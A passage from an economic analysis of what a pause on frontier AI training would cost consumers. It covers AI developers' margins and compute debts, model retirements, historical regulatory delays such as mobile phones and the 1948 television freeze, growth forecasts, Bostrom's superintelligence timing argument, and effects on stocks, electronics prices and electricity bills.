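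Epoch AI estimated the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports. For 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the revenue and total compute from the company's filing, and the cost of serving paying customers comes from Gan's limit of 27 percent. The resulting margin matches the 85 percent in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

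A margin that large leaves a lot of room for price cuts. If Anthropic had charged half as much for the same use, its revenue would still have been more than three times the compute cost of serving those customers. But it would have had to pay its staff and serve free users, and it would still have owed money for the chips it had been using for training.

A pause would save AI companies less on training chips than it seems, because a company can't always stop renting chips when it stops training. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A harder test is whether a company's revenue covers all its compute, including chips that a pause might leave idle. Anthropic's revenue was only 67 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*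 (2026), but $1.82 in the first half of 2026. The company made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion while still training new models, though that figure leaves out the cost of employees' stock and some other charges.

The third quarter was weaker. Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its compute costs, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan attributes the loss mainly to compute rented on short contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity, and to $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. A pause would probably reduce the need for short-term rentals, because Anthropic could use its research chips to serve customers.

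OpenAI's finances are weaker and less certain. Its audited 2025 accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. Epoch AI says OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. Half of that, about $8.3 billion, would have gone on inference for paying and free users together.

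So OpenAI's users appear to have covered the cost of the chips that served them. But if OpenAI had spent nothing on research compute, it would still have had costs of about $26 billion, almost twice its revenue. It could have cut some of those costs, such as research salaries, but a training pause still would not have made it profitable at 2025 prices. Its 2026 accounts may be very different, given that Anthropic's serving cost per dollar of revenue fell by at least three-quarters within months.

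### What could push prices up

Investors have paid for much of this growth because they expect better models. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, partly to "expand compute to meet growing demand" (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Investors who were counting on better models might refuse to put in more money during a long pause.

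Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could operate for some time without new money or higher revenue. Based on its 2025 figures, OpenAI would need one or the other much sooner.

Free versions are the most likely to disappear. A company offers them partly to win customers for later products, and in a long pause there would be no later products. It could show more advertising, lower usage limits or move free users to a weaker model. Spare chips, however, would make free service cheaper to provide. If free versions did disappear, many people would stop using AI. The median user in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues would give it up for about $11 a month, so a free user like that would be unlikely to pay $20.

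Debt is less of a threat to prices than its size suggests. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Tully counts $630 billion in major compute contracts. Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, which is about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

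A company can't charge more just because it owes money, though. A hotel with a large mortgage is still better off renting out a room cheaply than leaving it empty. Anthropic would have to pay for the chips whether or not it used them, so it would gain by selling inference at almost any price above the extra cost of running them. Falling prices could then make the debt harder to repay.

Users would suffer if a developer went bankrupt or if lenders stopped financing new data centers. In one arrangement that Epoch AI describes, a separate company borrows money to buy racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go toward the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would want to rent the chips to someone else. The new tenant would have no right to run Claude, so Claude's users could lose their service even though the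 chips were still in use.

Weaker competition is a more direct danger, because a pause that stopped newcomers from training frontier models would protect the companies that already had them. Some of these companies also depend on each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute and also compete with it, and Anthropic warns that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

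How much a protected company could charge depends on its customers' next-best option. The designer gets $30 a month of surplus from a chatbot that is worth $50 to her and costs $20. Suppose a service built on an open-weight model is worth $30 to her and costs $5, for a surplus of $25. The chatbot's developer could raise its price to $25 before she would do better to switch, costing her at most $5 a month. If she had no alternative, it could charge up to $50 and leave her with no surplus. There are at least five large American developers and many hosts of open-weight models, so the smaller loss is much more realistic unless the companies agree on prices or a regulator restricts the alternatives.

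### When developers retire a model

Developers withdraw old models even without a pause. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and restored the older model within days, but only for paying subscribers. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That could still have been several hundred thousand people.

Keeping a little-used model available costs more per user than keeping a popular one. A chip runs a model most cheaply when it handles many people's requests together, so a model with few users leaves some of the chip's capacity idle. Engineers also have to maintain the model and fix its security problems. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That would allow it to bring back a retired model, but it did not promise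 to keep all of them running.

A training pause should slow model retirements, since developers usually withdraw a model because they have a newer one. But a company could still save money by moving everyone to whichever of its models was cheapest to run. The designer's app might look and cost the same but give worse answers about her taxes. That would in effect be a price increase, and she might find it hard to prove that the answers had got worse.

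Open-weight models offer some protection because nobody can recall the copies. If one host drops a model or raises its price, another can offer it. But the largest models need data-center chips, so most people would still depend on a host to run them. A government could shut down hosts much more easily than it could find copies on home computers. Closed models lack this protection because other companies can't host them without the owner's permission. For example, only OpenAI and companies it has authorized, such as Microsoft, can lawfully host GPT-4o.

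If every closed model disappeared tomorrow, people could switch to open-weight models, which are currently about four months behind on Epoch AI's index. Most casual users would lose little quality if hosts had enough chips to serve everyone who switched.

### Terms that would protect users

The simplest protection would be to require developers to keep offering each model that was on sale when the pause began, or one that independent testers found at least as good, and to give perhaps a year's notice before withdrawing any model. The rule would also have to cover usage limits, because a company could otherwise keep its price at $20 but limit subscribers to five questions a day.

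Such a duty would not help users if the company failed. A regulator could require developers to deposit their weights with a trustee, who would license them to another host if the developer closed or stopped serving a model. The deposited weights would need very good security. For a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the risk of theft might well outweigh the benefit to users.

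The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers, which would help keep existing systems available at today's prices without anyone having to set a price. OpenAI would have to increase the share it uses for inference by about 40 percent from its 2025 level, and Anthropic might have to more than double its own. But a company could meet the minimum by serving large businesses, so the rule would protect consumers only if part of that compute went to ordinary subscriptions and free accounts.

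Letting companies train cheaper models that are no more capable than existing ones would probably do more for most users than any duty to serve. It would preserve one of the main ways AI has become cheaper and allow a rival to take over when a developer raised its prices or lost interest. Safety advocates reasonably object that cheaper models make dangerous abilities cheaper too, and that inspectors would struggle to tell a cheaper model from a better one until it had finished training. A government could limit the permission to models with weak cyber and biological abilities, which could still answer tax questions.

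A six-month pause would need little beyond a ban on suddenly withdrawing existing systems. In a pause lasting many years, a fixed price could become a problem. Better chips and software would keep making the same answers cheaper to produce. If the regulator treated $20 as the official price, companies might have little reason to charge less.

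## Medicines, discoveries and economic growth that would come later

The strongest argument that a pause would cost consumers a lot concerns benefits they can't yet value. The designer can put a price on her chatbot and make a fair guess about a slightly better one, but she can't say what she would pay for an undiscovered treatment for a disease she doesn't know she will get. If future models would bring medicines sooner or speed up economic growth, a pause could cost far more than surveys of today's users suggest.

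In a post reprinted on Marginal Revolution, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier writes that with a pause, the economy would lose years of compounding growth, more people would stay in absolute poverty, and patients would die waiting for medical advances. Krier accepts that some version of a pause might be worth considering, but wants very strong evidence for delaying a technology.

Nobody can measure those losses in advance. But regulators have delayed important products before, and economists have later estimated the resulting losses.

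### What it cost to wait for mobile phones

Voice mail and mobile phones reached Americans years after engineers had made them work. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what customers lost during the delays.

Before a product goes on sale, nobody can buy it at any price, so Hausman treats its price as if it were too high for anyone to pay. Economists call the lowest such price, at which the last willing customer drops out, the virtual price. When the product arrives at a lower price, customers gain the difference. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, their total gain is:

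Consumer surplus = ½ × number of customers × (virtual price − actual price)

The half is there because the keenest customer gains the whole difference and the least keen gains almost nothing.

For voice mail from local phone companies, Hausman estimated a virtual price of about $13 a month, while customers paid about $8. With 16 million subscribers, the formula gives ½ × 16 million × $5 × 12, or $480 million a year. Hausman thought $1.27 billion was more likely, because some customers would have paid much more than $13. A small business, for example, might otherwise have needed a second phone line at about $25 a month.

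AT&T asked to offer the service in 1981. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, refused to let the company run it as part of the ordinary phone network, and a court then barred the local phone companies from selling it. Those companies introduced it in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's estimate.

The delay in mobile phone service cost consumers far more. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in late 1983 because the FCC spent years deciding which companies should provide it. Hausman estimated that mobile phones were worth $24 billion to $50 billion a year to their users in 1994. If the 1983 market had resembled the 1994 one, the delay would have cost Americans $49.8 billion in 1983 alone. If prices had been 50 percent higher, the loss would have been $33.5 billion, and if demand had also been half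 as large, it would have been $16.7 billion. Hausman estimated the loss over the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

In a comment on Hausman's paper, the economist Ariel Pakes objected that the method adds up demand at prices nobody has observed, so its results depend heavily on assumptions. Pakes still found the low estimates convincing. Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist at the FCC, thought early mobile phones might have cost much more than Hausman assumed, since a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. The FCC's first plan, as Rosston also pointed out, would have given the market to a single company, while the delay at least gave customers two competing companies.

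People can lose from a delay in new technology even if they keep what they have. Americans kept their ordinary phones throughout the 1970s but still lost a great deal by not having mobile service. Asking them in advance would probably not have revealed this loss, since even AT&T, which had invented the mobile network, greatly underestimated demand. In the early 1980s it predicted about 1 million American subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

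But mobile phones were an extraordinary success, and economists who study delays tend to pick successes. Hausman also mentions Picturephone, a video telephone service that failed in the 1990s. Delaying it by ten years would have cost customers almost nothing, and nobody knows in advance which AI products will fail.

Mobile phones were also a new kind of product, whereas the designer's next chatbot would replace one that already does much of the same work. People in Scandinavia and Japan were using mobile phone networks before Americans could, but a training pause would hold back models that don't exist yet. If every country joined the pause, nobody could look abroad to see what they were missing.

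### The television freeze

On September 30, 1948, the FCC stopped approving new television stations while its engineers dealt with interference, on terms very close to those of a training pause. TIME's *Radio & TV* reported that the halt would last three to nine months. The 37 existing stations would keep broadcasting, and 87 others that already had construction permits could go ahead. The FCC's chairman reassured people who had bought sets that the outcome would "not affect present receivers at all."

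The freeze lasted three and a half years, more than four times the longest period the FCC had announced. When it ended in 1952, there were 108 stations and half the country still had no television, according to TIME's *Radio & TV*.

People within reach of a station kept buying televisions during the freeze on new station permits. The Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations* shows that the number of sets rose from 1.2 million at the end of 1948 to 17 million at the end of 1951, when 37 percent of homes had one. AI use could grow similarly during a pause, as more people adopted the models already on sale.

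Denver, by contrast, was about to get television in 1948, but its first station didn't go on the air until July 1952, according to Broadcast Pioneers of Colorado's *The TV Freeze*. Three more followed within two years, so people there had clearly been waiting for television.

Nobody seems to have calculated how much consumer surplus Denver lost. Marginal Revolution's *Television gets you to spend money* (2022) describes a study in which Woojin Kim found that, during the freeze, retail sales grew 3 to 4 percent more in counties with television than in counties without it. Car sales made up a third of the difference. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that consumers were better off, because some families may have bought a car because of an advertisement and later regretted it.

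Television also had effects that customers would not have considered when deciding what a set was worth to them. In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) compared areas that got television at different times and found that it lowered voter turnout, probably because people switched to it from newspapers and radio, which covered more politics. He estimates that television explains between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s.

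The comparison with AI is weakest on what people went without. Denver had no television at all, while people in a training pause would have chatbots and lack only better ones, much like viewers in New York who had to wait for extra channels. New York is the right comparison if future models would mainly be better chatbots. But if future models would cure diseases that no current model can help with, people with those diseases would go without any help from AI during a pause, as Denver went without television.

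By 1952 the FCC had also used the delay to add 70 channels and draw up a plan for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities. Supporters of an AI pause hope it would similarly improve safety. Even so, an official who promises a halt of a few months may badly underestimate its length.

### Whether new models make new discoveries

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that new models can do things old ones could not. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. A pause that began in 2024 would probably have postponed most of these proofs, because the models available then were much too weak to find them, however long people worked with them.

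Most consumers will never notice a mathematical proof, though some may eventually use software that depends on one. Proofs also suit AI unusually well because a computer can check every step, so a model can try thousands of ideas and quickly find out which ones work. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that AI's skill at well-defined problems could also speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. It could, but biologists would still have to test a model's promising ideas in cells, then animals, then people.

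Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients: two to find the molecule and eight for laboratory work, trials, approval and manufacturing. A model that found the molecule instantly would still leave an eight-year wait. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who favors rapid progress toward superintelligence, expects trials and the time needed to supply the whole world to keep AI from reducing death rates quickly, at least until superintelligence arrives (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026).

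Long trials postpone the loss from a pause but don't make it smaller. If the pause means that scientists find a molecule a year later, patients get the drug a year later, however long the trials take. If the drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, that delay means about 10,000 more deaths. At an assumed value of $10 million per life, the loss from this one drug is $100 billion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces that to about $51 billion, which is still nearly 30 percent of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate American users gain from all existing AI in a year.

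The loss would be much smaller if a shortage of ideas were not what slows new medicines. Drug companies may already have more promising molecules than they can afford to test. A new one would then have to wait, and finding it a year later might not delay any treatment. Better models could still help by picking the molecules most likely to work, since every failed trial uses money and volunteers that could have gone to another drug. How much a pause would harm patients therefore depends less on how long trials take than on whether better AI would lead to better drugs being tested.

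Drug regulation provides a long record of the effects of delaying products. When an agency holds back a good drug for a year, patients lose a year of its benefits, but delay sometimes saves lives. In the early 1960s the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. A calculation like Hausman's would have included the lost sales of thalidomide as a loss to customers, because people who didn't know about the danger would have bought the drug.

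Drug regulation is only partly comparable to a training pause. A drug regulator judges a finished product using trial results, and approves most of what works. A pause would stop developers from making the product, so nobody would collect the evidence that might justify releasing it. The licensing stage of the Sanders bill, which would follow the halt, would be closer to drug approval.

### Research that could continue

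Medical advances may not require better chatbots. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins but can't hold a conversation. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems like this, and Bostrom agrees that specialized AI could produce a medical breakthrough. If most of the medical benefit came from such systems, patients would lose little from a pause with that exemption.

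However, the exemption depends on the terms of the pause. A pause that allowed only inference would stop Google DeepMind from training the next AlphaFold, and MIRI's draft treaty would ban the largest scientific models. General-purpose models also do work that AlphaFold can't, such as reading thousands of papers, planning an experiment and writing the code to analyze it. Scientists would keep the current versions of these models but not get better ones.

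Researchers could do a lot with existing models. The strongest are only months old, so researchers can have tried them on only a small share of the questions they might help with. Someone studying a rare disease may gain more from learning to use this year's model than from waiting for next year's. This argument is more convincing for well-defined problems than for whole research projects, where Epoch AI found current models lacking.

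A short pause might therefore delay medicine by less than the length of the pause. If existing models and specialized programs could do half of what new general-purpose models would have done, the molecule in the example might arrive six months late after a one-year pause, and the loss would be about 5,000 lives instead of 10,000. The figure of one half is a guess, and it would probably shrink in a longer pause as scientists ran out of problems that existing models could solve.

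### What a year of lost growth would cost

Krier illustrates compounding with an example in which growth per person rises from 2 to 2.1 percent for one year and then returns to 2 percent. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, output would be about $30 billion higher the next year. That gap would grow along with the economy, and the cumulative gain would pass $1 trillion after about 26 years. Discounted at 7 percent, the gains would be worth about $600 billion, even if they lasted forever.

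This assumes that the economy never catches up after a pause, but it might. If engineers kept improving chips and algorithms during the pause, the first models trained afterward could be far better than the last ones trained before it, and make up some of the lost growth. Bostrom, however, counts such a jump as a danger, because people would have had no time to get used to the models in between.

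The loss to consumers also depends on how much growth AI would have added, and economists disagree widely about that. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* traces most of the disagreement to assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how fast firms adopt it and how thoroughly they reorganize.

Daron Acemoglu gets his low estimate by multiplying the share of the economy that AI affects by the savings on it. If AI cut the cost of tasks worth 5 percent of GDP by 10 percent, for example, productivity would rise by about 0.5 percent. Acemoglu expects AI to do well on tasks with a clear right answer and badly on those that need judgment about a particular situation, so he uses a small share and predicts that productivity will rise by less than 0.66 percent over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who assume that AI will affect a much wider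 range of jobs, predict a 7 percent rise in world GDP over the same period.

Charles Jones, writing in the summer of 2026, accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly but still expects only modest economic growth for a decade or two. According to Conversable Economist, Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has risen by far less than that.

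Jones argues that the slowest step in a process limits the whole, just as eight years of testing limit how much a faster discovery can help patients. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Making it free and unlimited would help, but would not make houses quicker to build. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent.

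Other economists use simple growth models in which AI can replace workers of every kind. The economy could then add workers by building more machines, which would help invent better ones. Growth could be ten or more times as fast as today.

The table applies these forecasts to a $30 trillion economy and spreads each gain evenly over the years. It also includes Alexander Arnon's estimate for the United States. The 20-year period used for Jones's illustration is an assumption made here. The last column shows how much lower output would be in the following year if a pause removed one year of the gain.

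| Forecast | Gain from AI | Average gain per year | Output lost in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.66% in 10 years | Under 0.07% | Under $20 billion |
| Arnon | 1.5% by 2035 | About 0.15% | About $45 billion |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 7% in 10 years | 0.7% | $210 billion |
| Jones, all cognitive labor automated | 19% in an assumed 20 years | About 0.95% | About $285 billion |
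| Explosive growth | Growth of 20% a year instead of 2% | 18% | $5.4 trillion |

For the lower forecasts, these figures exaggerate the cost of a training pause, because much of the gain would come from wider use of existing models. Arnon and a colleague, Kent Smetters, assume that current tools save about 25 percent of labor costs where firms use them, and that this could rise to 40 percent as systems improve. On those assumptions, three-eighths of the eventual saving depends on better AI, so a year without improvement would cost about $17 billion rather than $45 billion.

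Today's models haven't caused explosive economic growth, so nearly all of that gain would have to come from later models, and a pause would postpone it. People who expect more from AI therefore think the loss from a pause would be larger, both because they predict a bigger gain and because more of it depends on models that nobody has trained yet.

Some opponents of a pause compare it to halting electricity in 1880, because they expect AI to drive most future innovation. If they are right, exempting other technologies from the pause would not help much. But long-run growth stayed at about 2 percent even with electricity. Jones's account is harder to dismiss than Acemoglu's estimate because it takes the rapid progress of recent years as given. For a pause of a year or two, a cost of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year looks much more plausible than trillions.

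Companies would keep some of that output as profit instead of passing it all on to consumers. But GDP leaves out free services and most of the value of a longer life. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more for human well-being than anything AI does for growth.

### Bostrom's argument from longer lives

Bostrom's paper takes that idea to its limit. It asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if all that matters is how long and how well people now alive will live. The simplest version has these premises:

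- Without superintelligence, people alive today will live for another 40 years on average.
- With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
- Launching it has some chance, x, of killing everyone immediately.

A launch then lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever the risk x is below about 97 percent. The threshold is that high mainly because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the risk would have to be below about 33 percent.

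Bostrom's 97 percent risk figure comes from a choice between launching at once and never launching, and he doesn't recommend accepting that risk. His later models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Waiting also has a death toll, since about 170,000 people die every day.

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's basic timing formula implies launching when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of work at that point would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived a launch.

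The best date to launch superintelligence depends on Bostrom's assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less. People who dislike gambling with their lives should also wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. An effective treatment for aging that did not require superintelligence could justify waiting for decades.

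Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system that is nearly ready to launch, because they can then test that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. A training pause today would come earlier, when he thinks delay improves safety less. He warns that an early pause could make people less willing to accept a later one, or could become permanent. He also says his models alone do not support any particular policy.

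The largest gap in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that Bostrom never estimates the chance of a treatment for aging without superintelligence, even though it could change his answer by decades. The web version opens with a note that it leaves out other important factors. In the online discussion, one critic said the calculation had almost no relevance to policy. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, called it one possible part of a fuller moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent.

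Bostrom's argument shows how much consumers could lose if a pause delayed a superintelligence that would end aging, but it provides no evidence that such a system is close. Someone who thinks next year's models will mostly just write better code can accept all of his arithmetic and still expect consumers to lose little from a one-year pause.

Some opponents of a pause think "cost" is too mild a word. They argue that a government that stops companies from developing a cure harms the patients who die waiting, just as forcing a surgeon to stop operating harms the patient. Others reply that the disease kills those patients, and that nobody accuses a scientist of harming people by retiring a year before a discovery. The dispute is about who is to blame and doesn't change how much the patients lose.

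These gains depend on AI development going well, because a cure can't help people whom an uncontrolled AI has already killed. If there were a 20 percent chance of that, the expected value of the $100 billion drug would fall to $80 billion, before subtracting anything for the catastrophe itself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that delaying safe superintelligence could mean significant losses for people alive today. He still thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilization would slow down considerably as AI became more powerful, and would want to be able to stop if the evidence of danger grew.

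## Effects on savings, electricity bills and the price of electronics

The designer has a retirement account in a fund that follows the American stock market, and her laptop is four years old. A pause on frontier training could affect her savings, her electricity bill and the price of her next laptop. It would affect her neighbor, who has never used a chatbot, in much the same way. Both would probably lose some of their savings, at least for a while, and might pay less for their next computer.

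### A forecast for share prices

In May 2026, a private investor published a model of how the stock market would react to a pause. In its main scenario, an international agency strictly limits AI development for two years, starting in 2028. Companies cut spending on training by 90 percent, and AI progresses at a fifth of its usual speed. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, falls 27.8 percent immediately and is still down 17.6 percent a year later.

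| Part of the market | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chip companies | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Companies selling AI applications | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Large cloud and technology companies | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Everything else | 12.0% | 0.6% |

Someone with $100,000 in an index fund would lose $27,800 at first and still be down $17,600 after a year. Shares in companies outside AI would recover almost completely, so a pension's lasting losses would depend on how much of it was invested in AI.

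The immediate fall ranges from 22.2 percent, if most of AI's value comes from using and refining existing models, to 31.2 percent, if the next big gains need new training. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a fall of 27.5 percent for a one-year pause and 29.6 percent for a four-year one. This is probably because, under the model's assumptions, regulation holds AI to half its unrestricted rate of progress after the pause, so most of the lost revenue comes in the 2030s.

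The model also assumes that without a pause, economic growth would climb to 30 percent a year by 2040 and AI revenue would reach about $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces now. The investor offers the growth rate mainly as a guess at what markets will believe in 2028. If markets expected growth closer to the usual 2 percent, share prices would have risen less before the pause and would have less far to fall.

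The investor, who owned AI stocks and was gradually selling some of them, calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. One line of the output lists an implied loss of about $840 trillion for the AI sector, although the model values the whole sector at $37 trillion. The forecast is best read as a guess about a pause that surprises investors who expect AI to transform the economy.

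### From share prices to household spending

People tend to spend less when their shares lose value. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimates that they spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of stock wealth they lose (Horwich, 2026, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*). Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, uses 2 cents and calculates that American households would lose about $10 trillion if share prices fell by a quarter. These figures, applied to the investor's median forecast, imply an initial loss of about $11 trillion and a drop in spending of $220 billion to $330 billion a year, or around 1 percent of the economy. If the market then recovered as the model predicts, the drop would shrink to between $140 billion and $210 billion a year.

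Most of the loss would fall on wealthy households, because the richest 10 percent own almost 90 percent of the stocks and mutual funds that Americans hold. The other 90 percent of households would lose roughly $9,000 each on average, though many own no shares and would lose nothing. Someone who retired during the pause might have to sell while prices were low, while a 30-year-old would have decades for the market to recover.

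Share prices usually fall because investors expect lower profits or have become more worried about risk, so a fall is not itself a loss of consumer surplus. If competition cut the price of the designer's chatbot from $20 a month to $10, she would gain $10 a month at the developer's expense, and its shares would probably fall. With a pause, she could miss out on the extra $8 a month from a better model while the developer still collected its $20.

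The lost wealth still matters to shareholders, so an account of household losses should list it separately. Adding the drop in their spending would mostly count the same loss twice. But the account should include the harm this drop does to other people, such as a waiter who loses his job because customers have stopped eating out.

### The data center boom and its debts

A pause could also slow the construction of data centers, which has contributed less to the American economy than its size suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the boom had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not count toward American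 output. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect was about 0.6 percent. If the extra spending and the rise in share prices both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which is well short of a recession.

In February, Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed a third of US growth to AI spending and gains in technology shares, according to *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks* (Edwards, 2026). Furman's estimate is lower, partly because in the simulation the boom raises interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. If the boom slowed, mortgages would probably become cheaper, and builders could hire some of the workers now building data centers.

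The Federal Reserve's model treats the end of a boom as roughly the boom in reverse, but booms that depend on borrowing can end much more abruptly. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), capital spending by five of the largest technology companies will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, will be more than the cash their operations bring in. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, around 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

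The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to another. The warning was about AI investment in general rather than a pause, and the Bank considered British banks resilient. But pension funds and insurers buy corporate bonds, so a pause that left new data centers without tenants could hurt savers who own no technology shares. Lenders to a single data center built for training would be at greater risk than people who hold the bonds of a company as profitable as Microsoft.

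For most households, wages matter more than shares. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on employment have been small and mixed so far, although *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points to early evidence that employers are hiring fewer young workers. If later models would have replaced more workers, a pause would protect those workers' incomes for a time, partly at their customers' expense. For example, the designer would still pay her accountant the $600 that a better model would have saved her.

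### Dearer computers and phones

The AI boom has already made computers more expensive, because data centers need enormous numbers of memory chips and manufacturers can't expand production quickly. Economists at JPMorgan Chase expect the cost of some memory chips to rise by as much as 400 percent between 2024 and the end of 2026 (Rugaber, 2026, *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat*). In June, Apple raised its prices for laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent, which took one high-end MacBook from $1,699 to $1,999.

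Phones are getting more expensive too. *当AI成为通胀发动机*, by 研外之意, reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects the price of cheap phones to rise by about $30 and that of the most expensive by $150 to $200. A manufacturer can also keep a phone at $199 by giving it less memory, so the buyer gets a worse phone for the same money.

These increases understate what consumers have lost, because electronics used to get cheaper every year. Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, found that prices for video and information equipment rose by 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026. Between 2015 and 2019 they had fallen by 6.5 percent a year. On the old trend, the price of a $1,000 computer would have fallen to $935 after a year. Instead it rose to $1,122, which is $187 more.

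Americans spent $329 billion on information-processing equipment in 2025. If the same difference applied to all of it, they would be paying about $60 billion a year more than on the old trend, or roughly $460 per household. AI demand probably explains most of this extra cost, since tariffs have largely not applied to these goods.

Mehrotra and Waugh calculate that the change added about 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. According to 杨 in *AI加剧美国通胀？*, Goldman Sachs expects memory alone to add a similar 0.36 points at its peak in November. 研外之意 estimates that direct price increases add only 0.07 to 0.09 points. That estimate leaves out what consumers would have saved if electronics had kept getting cheaper, so the higher ones are a better guide to what the boom has cost them.

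### Electricity bills

The evidence on electricity is less clear. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), from the Electric Power Research Institute, found that data centers modestly lowered American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Doubling data center capacity reduced residential prices by about 4 percent, even after the researchers accounted for the fact that data centers tend to locate where power is cheap.

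The likely reason is that much of the cost of a power system is fixed. Suppose a region's lines and power plants cost $1 billion a year and customers buy 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of fixed costs. If a data center buys another billion kilowatt-hours and needs no new lines or plants, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour drops to about 9 cents.

Researchers at Rutgers (2026) called the evidence that data centers affect household bills "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude." Their comparison of whole utility areas found bills about $0.35 a month higher when each utility counted equally, and $2 lower when utilities with more households counted more. Neither result was statistically significant. Some local estimates showed higher bills four or five years after a data center opened, but the pattern was not clear across whole utility areas.

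A University of Southern California study found that a location's first data center added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the part of the wholesale price that reflects congestion on power lines, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don’t Blame the Data Centers*. A typical American home uses about 0.9 megawatt-hours a month, so its bill would rise by about $2 a month if the utility passed on the full amount.

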